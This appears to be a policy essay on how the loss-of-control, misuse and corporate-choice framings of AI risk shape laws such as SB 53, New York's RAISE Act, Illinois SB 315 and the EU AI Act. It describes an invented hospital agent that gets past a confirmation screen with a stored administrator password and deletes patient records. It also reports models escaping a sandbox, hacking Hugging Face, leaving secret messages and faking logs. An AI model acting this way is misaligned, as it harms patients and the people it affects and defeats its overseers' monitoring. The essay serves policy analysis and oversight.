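# Loss of control, misuse or corporate choice: how the framing of AI risk affects regulation and accountability

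## What are the competing framings of AI risk, and what does a framing do?

A framing of AI risk is a way of describing how artificial intelligence (AI) does harm, who or what causes that harm, and what somebody should do about it. Researchers, companies and governments variously describe the danger as a machine that escapes human control, a person who misuses a powerful tool, or the result of decisions by the companies that build and sell the technology. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced the worry about control in the early days of computer science. It has regained prominence partly because some researchers now expect highly capable systems sooner than they used to, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

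The choice of framing matters because a single event often fits every framing. For example, a company may sell an AI system without a safeguard, a person may give it a bad instruction, and the system may then do something harmful. Anyone describing the event has to choose which of these to put first.

### Entman's account of framing

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame something is to select parts of what people perceive and make them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote one reading. A frame can define a problem (what is happening and what harm it does), diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment on whoever or whatever caused it, and recommend a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors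 and recommended US support for the other side. Not every frame performs all four functions, and one sentence can perform several at once.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman drew on an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 people to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain programme.

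Entman's own cautions about framing are reasons not to apply that result directly to AI policy. The disease was imaginary, so participants had little else to go on, whereas regulators and judges usually know much more than one question tells them. People with firm beliefs may overlook a frame or argue with it, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone. He also gave as much weight to what a frame omits as to what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered a choice between immediate war and sanctions probably followed by war. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside this frame, and a critic who proposed it had little chance of influencing policy.

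### Three framings of the danger

In the loss-of-control framing, the main danger is AI systems acting outside effective human control. In the misuse framing, it is people using AI systems to do harm, for instance to commit fraud, break into computers or build a weapon. In the human-choice framing, harm from AI comes from the decisions and power of the companies and institutions that build, sell and deploy it. People can agree that AI systems misbehave, criminals misuse them and companies cut corners, and still disagree about which of these to call the problem.

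*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests voiced on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk, the danger that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, differed over causes and forecasts but rarely over current facts. The guests left about 40 percent of their definitions and 42.5 percent of their value judgments unstated, compared with about 9 percent of their factual claims. In Entman's terms, speakers are most likely to take a frame's problem definition and moral judgment for granted. This evidence is indirect because the study compares optimists with pessimists rather than the three framings, and it covers only guests on one technically minded podcast.

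The claim that the problem is people, not machines, covers two positions that have little in common. In the misuse framing the user is at fault, and in the human-choice framing the company is. A company can therefore agree that people are the problem while blaming its customers. Those who blame users will want account bans, prosecutions and models that refuse dangerous requests, while those who blame companies will want duties on developers and perhaps slower releases.

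The published literature on AI risk tends to blur the line between harms caused by AI systems and harms caused by the people behind them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that researchers have described, codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether the harm is intended. It consistently codes misuse as human and intentional, and mostly codes unfair discrimination and false information as unintentional and caused by the AI system. A defender of the human-choice framing would object that somebody chose the training data, saw or skipped the test results, and approved the sale. *TASRA* (Critch, 2023) sorts risks more finely, by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. This classification can include a careless company as well as a malicious user.

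Companies' safety documents mostly use two framings, loss of control and misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which NAVER, a South Korean internet company, sorts the harms that people fear into these two categories. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI likewise treats loss of control and malicious use as the two major categories. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists "mistakes" and "structural risks" as well as misuse and misalignment (an AI system's tendency to act against its makers' or users' intentions), but its strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It would be unfair to call these omissions evasive, because engineers write such documents to list what engineers can mitigate, and DeepMind says it sets structural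 risks aside because each often needs a bespoke approach. Still, a regulator who assumed that a company's two categories covered every risk would overlook the company itself as a source of risk.

### What "control" means, and who loses it

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It describes two ways of losing control. In active loss of control, the system undermines oversight, for example by obscuring what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may come from misalignment. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, either because they hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to check, or because they trust the systems so much that they don't check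 them. Competition can push companies or governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

Passive loss of control consists of human decisions to stop overseeing AI systems, often under commercial pressure, and involves no machine resisting control. A defender of the human-choice framing could argue that nearly all of it fits that framing. Researchers have focused mostly on active, unintended loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and mentions passive ones in a footnote.

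The 2026 edition also changed the definition of loss of control. In 2025 a loss-of-control scenario was one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2026 regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and the report treats everyday misbehaviour by current systems separately, as a reliability problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because it is narrow and reserves emergency planning for catastrophic cases. Other people use the term so loosely that even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail counts. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". Charlotte Stix and colleagues have tried to clarify the term by grading cases on severity and on how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A "deviation" is low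 on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could enable active loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that experiments point towards the risk but have serious limits, above all that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. This is not an estimate of probability. The review excluded passive loss of control, and its evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind the most advanced systems when the review was written.

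Chin and colleagues think most of this literature starts in the wrong place, because it discusses losing control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, they point out, will still go hungry. On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

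- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate goals that fit the larger ones.

Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and which level of goal it concerns. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some of its ability to do justice, even though no AI system has taken it over.

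By this broad definition, loss of control has existed for a long time, and the definition alone does not separate a minor failure from a catastrophe. But it does require anyone using it to specify who has lost control of what, a question other definitions tend to answer only implicitly. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's viewpoint and say control fails when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The Institute for Security and Technology, whose definition *Signals in the Noise* reproduces, takes the viewpoint of the human operator, who can no longer prevent bad outcomes or return the system to a safe state. These two definitions can easily give different answers about the same system, because an operator may be unable to control a system that its developer could quickly switch off.

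### Catastrophe under every framing

Catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale (laws set their own thresholds), belongs to all three framings, though people often associate it with machines escaping human control. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces a description of dangerous AI capabilities in which mass harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

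Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that the remedies can conflict. They argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents that are generally intelligent, could be catastrophic, but that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. A system that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods that avoid this tradeoff are possible in principle, but that many current methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A regulator who worried only about loss of control might therefore fund research that increases the risk of misuse.

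Corporate recklessness is another route to disaster. The sources disagree about how serious this risk is, and their disagreement is more about how companies behave under competition than about the technology. DeepMind's paper argues that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because no adversary is involved and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should catch most errors. That is reasonable if companies do the testing. However, *Unmitigated?* lists among its risks a race between developers that makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards when these are costly or slow.

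AI risk can come from concentrated power as well as carelessness. The 2025 edition predicted that a few companies would dominate decisions about general-purpose AI. It warned that a flaw in one model used across finance, health care and other critical sectors could make many institutions fail at once.

The loss-of-control framing also depends on human decisions. The 2026 edition lists three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario: a system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. The third condition is a human choice, usually made with money at stake.

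### One accident, told three ways

Suppose a hospital schedules appointments with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps with little human involvement. A software company built the agent on a model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). The software company gave the agent permission to edit the whole patient database because setting narrower permissions would have delayed the launch. The hospital's managers later dropped the nightly check of the agent's changes to save staff time. One evening, a clerk who wants to hide overdue cases from an auditor tells the agent to bring the waiting list to zero by any means. The agent tries to delete the records of 3,000 waiting patients. When a confirmation screen blocks it, it completes the deletions with an administrator's password stored on the same server. Several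 patients miss urgent treatment.

The case is invented. Each column of the table uses only facts from the story and gets none of them wrong.

| Entman's function | Loss-of-control framing | Misuse framing | Human-choice framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the problem | An agent got around a safeguard and destroyed records before anyone could stop it | A clerk used a scheduling tool to falsify a waiting list | A company sold, and a hospital installed, an agent with far more access than scheduling needs |
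| Names the cause | The agent reached its target by a route nobody had intended | The clerk's dishonest instruction | The launch deadline, the broad permissions and the cancelled nightly check |
| Passes a moral judgment | Unsettled: either nobody could have known, or it was reckless to release such a system | The clerk did wrong; the company made a tool | The company and the managers put speed and savings before patients |
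| Recommends a remedy | Containment tests, monitoring and a dependable way to halt the agent | Dismissal or prosecution of the clerk; filters that refuse such instructions | Legal duties on sellers and hospitals, outside audits, compensation for patients |

A hospital that acts only on the misuse column will sack the clerk but leave the agent with access to every record, while one that acts only on the loss-of-control column may buy a better monitoring tool from the same company on the same terms. These are examples of the omission Entman describes, which can happen without anyone being dishonest.

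Whether the accident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The agent's use of the password looks like active loss of control, and the cancelled check looks like passive loss of control. Under the 2026 edition's definition, the accident is probably neither and would count as a reliability failure, because the hospital's technicians can turn the agent off and restore the files from a backup. On the account by Chin and colleagues, the hospital lost control of its records and of some patients' treatment, while the agent gained nothing.

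The unsettled cell in the table matters most for responsibility. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, summarises the political scientist Deborah Stone's scheme, which sorts the causal stories people tell in politics into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones. In an accidental story, such as one about a hurricane, no one is at fault. In an intentional story, someone knowingly caused harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. "The agent escaped control" can be told as either kind of story. The software company's lawyers will call it bad luck with a new technology, while the patients' lawyers will ask why the company sold something it could not control.

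### Accountability, blame and liability

Asking who is responsible for the lost records raises at least three questions, which can have different answers. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Moral blame is the judgment that a person did wrong. It ordinarily requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts or regulators enforce.

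The hospital's chief executive may have to explain the deletions to a health regulator even though she had barely heard of the agent, so she would be accountable without being much to blame. Most people would blame the clerk, but the patients' lawyers will probably sue the hospital or the software company, which have the money to pay. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent, the software company would have to pay even if its engineers had been careful. The public might blame the frontier developer for rushing its model to market even if a court found that it had broken no legal duty.

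A change of framing could therefore shift one of these without changing the others. A newspaper that writes "rogue AI" may soften public anger at the software company, but a judge in a negligence case would still ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected harm of that kind. Similarly, a responsibility gap arises when no human seems to have had the control or knowledge that blame for a harm requires, but someone can still be liable, because a legislature can decide who pays. The 2026 edition lists attributing liability for harm by AI agents among the open challenges for policymakers, particularly where several agents interact and it is hard to tell when or how the failure occurred.

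Two claims about the effects of framing need testing. The first is that the prevailing description of AI risk shapes what regulators look at and what they neglect. According to Koçak and colleagues, some advocates of "responsible development" hold a version of this claim, since they regard the focus on existential risk as a diversion from nearer problems such as misinformation and disruption to jobs. Evidence that regulators who talk mostly about catastrophe police ordinary harms just as hard would count against it. The second claim is that describing the machine as the one that acted determines who is held responsible for the harm, and usually allows its makers to escape blame. The hospital case gives some reason to doubt this, because the company's lawyers used the loss-of-control story to excuse the company and the patients' lawyers used the same story to accuse it.

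## How does each framing decide what a law covers?

An AI law has to specify which events it covers and who must act on them, so legal texts are a good place to test whether framing steers regulation. The texts differ in what triggers a duty, who bears it, which harms count, and what the duty requires. Recent laws in the European Union (EU) and the American states follow two main designs. Some start from the most powerful models and the disasters they might cause, and others from a use of AI, such as hiring, and the people it affects.

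### Laws written with catastrophe in mind

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses both designs. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to companies that put such models on the European market. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

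A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Its signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Weapons and hacking mostly fit the misuse framing, while manipulation could fit either misuse or loss of control, depending on whether a person intended it. None of the four is about the company's own conduct. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and signatories must look for these risks too, so European regulators have some room to ask about harms that aren't on the list.

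The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has a much tighter definition. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

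- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition draws on all three framings. Help with weapons is misuse, and the other two kinds of conduct are loss of control. Corporate choice appears at the start of the definition, which lists the developer's own activities as contributing to the harm. But a company's carelessness creates a catastrophic risk under the definition only if it could lead a model to do one of the listed things on the required scale. The single-incident rule also excludes damage that accumulates, such as a scoring system wrongly refusing loans to a million people, one at a time.

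SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), changes them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
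- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The act never defines "loss of control", so a court would have to choose a definition. As the hospital example showed, different definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same accident. Whichever definition the court chose, a model's escape would not count under that heading if it hurt nobody.

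Other parts of SB 53 cover the company's own conduct. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The California Legislature set no safety standard, so each company decides what to promise. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its promises or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The act also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a danger to the authorities.

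A company can therefore be accused of violating SB 53 even if no accident has occurred. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the act with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The states differ mostly in how closely they examine the company itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more. This ownership rule is one of the few provisions in these laws that address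 who holds power over a frontier developer. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The RAISE Act also has a clause on blame, under which nothing in the act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer could use this clause to blame a malicious user or perhaps, under the word "factor", the unpredictable behaviour of its own model. The clause preserves the argument but does not guarantee that anyone will accept it. Another section leaves every duty under other laws intact.

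The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies yearly audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028, as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the legislature passed, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety policies. An advocate of the human-choice framing would want this scrutiny of how people run a company. But the law is about catastrophe, so the auditors' remit does not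 include how a company treats job applicants or its chatbot's ordinary users.

### Laws written for uses and decisions

The other half of the EU's AI Act regulates AI by what people use it for. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other uses as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. The company that sells a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it. The EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later.

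The harms covered are smaller and more personal than in California. An injury to one person can count as a serious incident, as can a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Freshfields explains that the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure.

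Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination had a similar design. In its original form, it covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential" decision about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance or health care. The law required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination. An employer would have had to assess the system's impact, tell applicants that it was using AI, and offer rejected applicants a way to appeal. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. California's 2026 ban is narrower and applies only when AI alone decides to fire a worker.

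| Law | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | Harms that count | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models with systemic risk | A highly capable model on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The company that provides the model | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | The developer | More than 50 people dead or badly injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents; in Illinois, undergo audits |
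| EU high-risk rules | A listed use, such as hiring or credit | The seller and the organisation using the system | Harm to a person's health, safety or fundamental rights | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight |
| Colorado's original 2024 text | A system that makes or strongly influences a consequential decision | The developer and the organisation using the system | Unlawful discrimination | Take reasonable care, assess impact, offer an appeal |

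Use-based laws come closer to the human-choice framing, because they regulate choices such as an employer's decision to buy a screening tool and rely on it. But they focus on decisions made with AI about particular people, so they usually don't cover a frontier developer's decision to shorten its safety tests or bring forward a release.

### Why some laws count computing power

People who think the danger lies in a model's capabilities will want the law to apply before anyone has used the model, so the law can't define its coverage by use. It can rely on computing power instead, because a developer knows roughly how much it plans to use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell before training that the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A computing threshold does well on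 both counts, although it only roughly tracks how dangerous a model is.

The revenue threshold has a different purpose, which is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The California Legislature stated this aim in its findings, where it also acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Revenue is a fact about the company rather than the model, so the threshold fits the human-choice framing better than it fits the other two, though a company with few sales can still train a dangerous model. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a small developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

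Gavin Newsom, California's governor, cited this weakness of thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He had a point, since a tool that sorts job applications or writes fraudulent emails needs far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also has a computing threshold, so the objection can't fully explain which bill became law.

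Triggers based on use have the opposite weakness. They work when a system has a clear purpose, and they can cover small, cheap models that affect many people. They are much harder to apply to a general assistant that writes both poems and computer code, or to a model that has not left the laboratory. Legislators also have to keep adding to the list of covered uses as people think of new ones.

The misuse framing fits neither design well. It focuses on a particular user's intention, which a developer can't know when it trains a model and a seller often can't know when it sells one. Laws on frontier models therefore regulate a few capabilities that would be disastrous if misused, and leave other misuse to criminal law.

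### Three cases under the same laws

The table applies these rules to three simple cases. In the first, an AI agent under test at a frontier developer breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt. In the second, a hiring tool rejects older applicants because of their age. In the third, a chatbot built on a frontier model helps a user plan a shooting, which he carries out.

| Case | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU rules on general-purpose models | Laws on uses and decisions |
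|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under test enters another firm's systems | Probably no duty to report, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | No clear duty if the model is unreleased; arguable if a released model took part | Nothing applies, because nobody used AI to make a decision about a person |
| Hiring tool rejects older applicants | Nothing applies, however many people it rejects | Nothing for a small specialised model; arguable if the tool runs on a very large one | The EU's high-risk rules apply once they take effect; Colorado's original text would have applied |
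| User gets help in planning a shooting | No duty to report | Possibly a report, if the model's output contributed to a death or serious injury | Probably nothing, because a general chatbot has no listed use |

Each design covers the case its drafters had in mind and little else, which supports the claim that framing steers regulation. The cells show whether AI-specific law gives a regulator a reason to look at the company that made the system. A harm with an empty cell may still be illegal under other laws. For example, age-discrimination law applies to an employer whether or not it uses AI, and a user who plans a shooting commits a crime.

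The result for the shooting is the most surprising, because catastrophic-risk laws are supposed to cover misuse. Even if the attacker had killed 60 people, which would exceed the casualty threshold, the massacre would not count as a catastrophe under any of the three state laws. The chatbot did not help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without human oversight or evade anyone's control. The legislatures adopted a version of the misuse framing in which coverage depends on the type of weapon as well as the number of victims.

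European rules might produce a report in the same case, and a more useful one. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Act legal, a company's report to the AI Office must include a root-cause analysis. The company has to describe which model outputs led to the incident, directly or indirectly, what the user had typed, and whether any safeguards failed. A regulator with this analysis can consider the user, the model and the company together. California's reporting form has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

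### Toner's claim about unreleased models

The first case in the table is close to a real one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one public and one unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Helen Toner, who runs a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, responded a week later in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). She argued that none of the policies meant to manage the risks of frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government agency. She also criticised the White House's practice of testing models before their release, because companies use their best models internally long before they release them.

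The American laws largely support her claim about disclosure. Only California's was in force in July, and the other two states define an incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with each kind of critical safety incident. They ruled out the three that require actual harm, which left only the one about deception. It was then unclear whether the models had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exemption for evaluations arguably did not apply. They thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. They concluded that a duty to report was far from clear and arguably absent.

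California's officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was trying to make its models deceive it.

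Evidence published after the hearing weakens Snow's conclusion a little. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR reported in late August that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring, so a lawyer could now argue that the deception category applied after all. The dispute about catastrophic risk would remain.

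The European position is also less clear than Toner implied. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, notes that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report incidents applies only to models already on it. That is a good argument about the unreleased model, which OpenAI has described as chiefly responsible, but a weaker one about the public model that also took part. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so the AI Office could at least have asked OpenAI why the public model's involvement did not count.

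OpenAI did file a report with the EU about a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. But TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that nobody has explained which obligation the report was filed under. OpenAI may have filed it as a precaution, so the filing doesn't prove that the company had to report the incident.

Toner's wider claim that policy overlooks what companies do internally needs more qualification, because some state laws address internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule.

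They are weak, however. A summary of a risk assessment need not mention a particular accident. The developer has to send a summary of "any assessment", so what the state learns depends on how often and how well the company assesses itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to do fewer or less rigorous assessments if the law sets no minimum standard. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Even if SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, it would have required disclosure only to a state agency, not to the public.

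Toner's proposal would change what triggers the law. She compares AI companies with chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee what happens on site as well as the product that leaves it. She suggests that the tests companies now run before a release also be run on their best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. In the longer run, government examiners might work inside AI companies, as they already do in large banks. Her proposal combines the loss-of-control and human-choice framings, because fear of what the models may do becomes a reason to supervise how the company operates.

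Arnold and Llerena would change the reporting rule so that companies report events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Under the present rule, officials may need the details of an incident to decide whether they are entitled to them, an oddity the change would remove. It would also create more paperwork, and perhaps many reports of trivial mishaps. California's emergency-services office has defended the present rule's narrower scope, stating that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

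The attack suggests that framing alone does not decide what a law covers. A model breaking out of its test environment is close to what people picture when they hear "loss of control", and SB 53 lists loss of control as a reportable event. The act probably did not apply, however, because the legislature also required death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he is not neutral, as the bill's author and now a candidate for Congress. SB 1047 had the same catastrophic-risk framing as SB 53, but it would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Two bills with the same framing could therefore have treated the same event differently. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen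 the AI law it once fought*.

### The categories in developers' own frameworks

Much of what these laws enforce depends on documents the companies write. SB 53 and its counterparts require a large developer to follow its own framework, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to submit one. If a framework leaves out a kind of risk, regulators may have little to hold the company to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks, which mostly cover capabilities that outsiders might misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on having a process to find risks that nobody has yet listed. They also cover loss of control, but the companies tend to offer research plans for it rather than the concrete safeguards they offer against misuse. This imbalance is partly excusable because engineers know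 how to filter dangerous requests and close a user's account, but nobody yet has a dependable method of controlling a system that works against its overseers.

The company's own conduct falls under governance, not misuse or loss of control. Under governance, a framework is supposed to explain who makes decisions and who checks them. Many companies have written least about this. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. According to the study, such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

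Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. These figures need some caution because the study graded documents, so a company with good habits and a thin document would score badly. The criteria also came from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors, and they drew on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their procedures. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

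The wording of the frameworks matters as much as their categories. Many companies promise only that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate". Several measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any one company breaking its word. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but according to the study, it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The attorney general has very little to enforce if a company has promised only to consider pausing. The law therefore puts a more careful company, which has promised to pause under stated conditions, at greater legal risk, unless regulators or auditors insist that the others make promises specific enough to be enforced.

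## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Laws and company frameworks that concentrate on catastrophe leave out much of what already goes wrong with AI. Critics of that emphasis often claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and injury to users. The editors of the journal *Nature* made this claim in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was posing risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to critics like these, asks why people shouldn't care about both. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although the Lords accepted that nobody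 could rule out a catastrophe.

The distraction claim is causal, and each step needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the steps separately. Some critics argue that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts from present harms. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money made present harms harder to address.

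The claim also treats public and government attention as the same thing. A person can easily worry about two dangers at once, but an agency with one team of investigators has to decide where to send it. Evidence about public attention therefore may not apply to government attention, and vice versa.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

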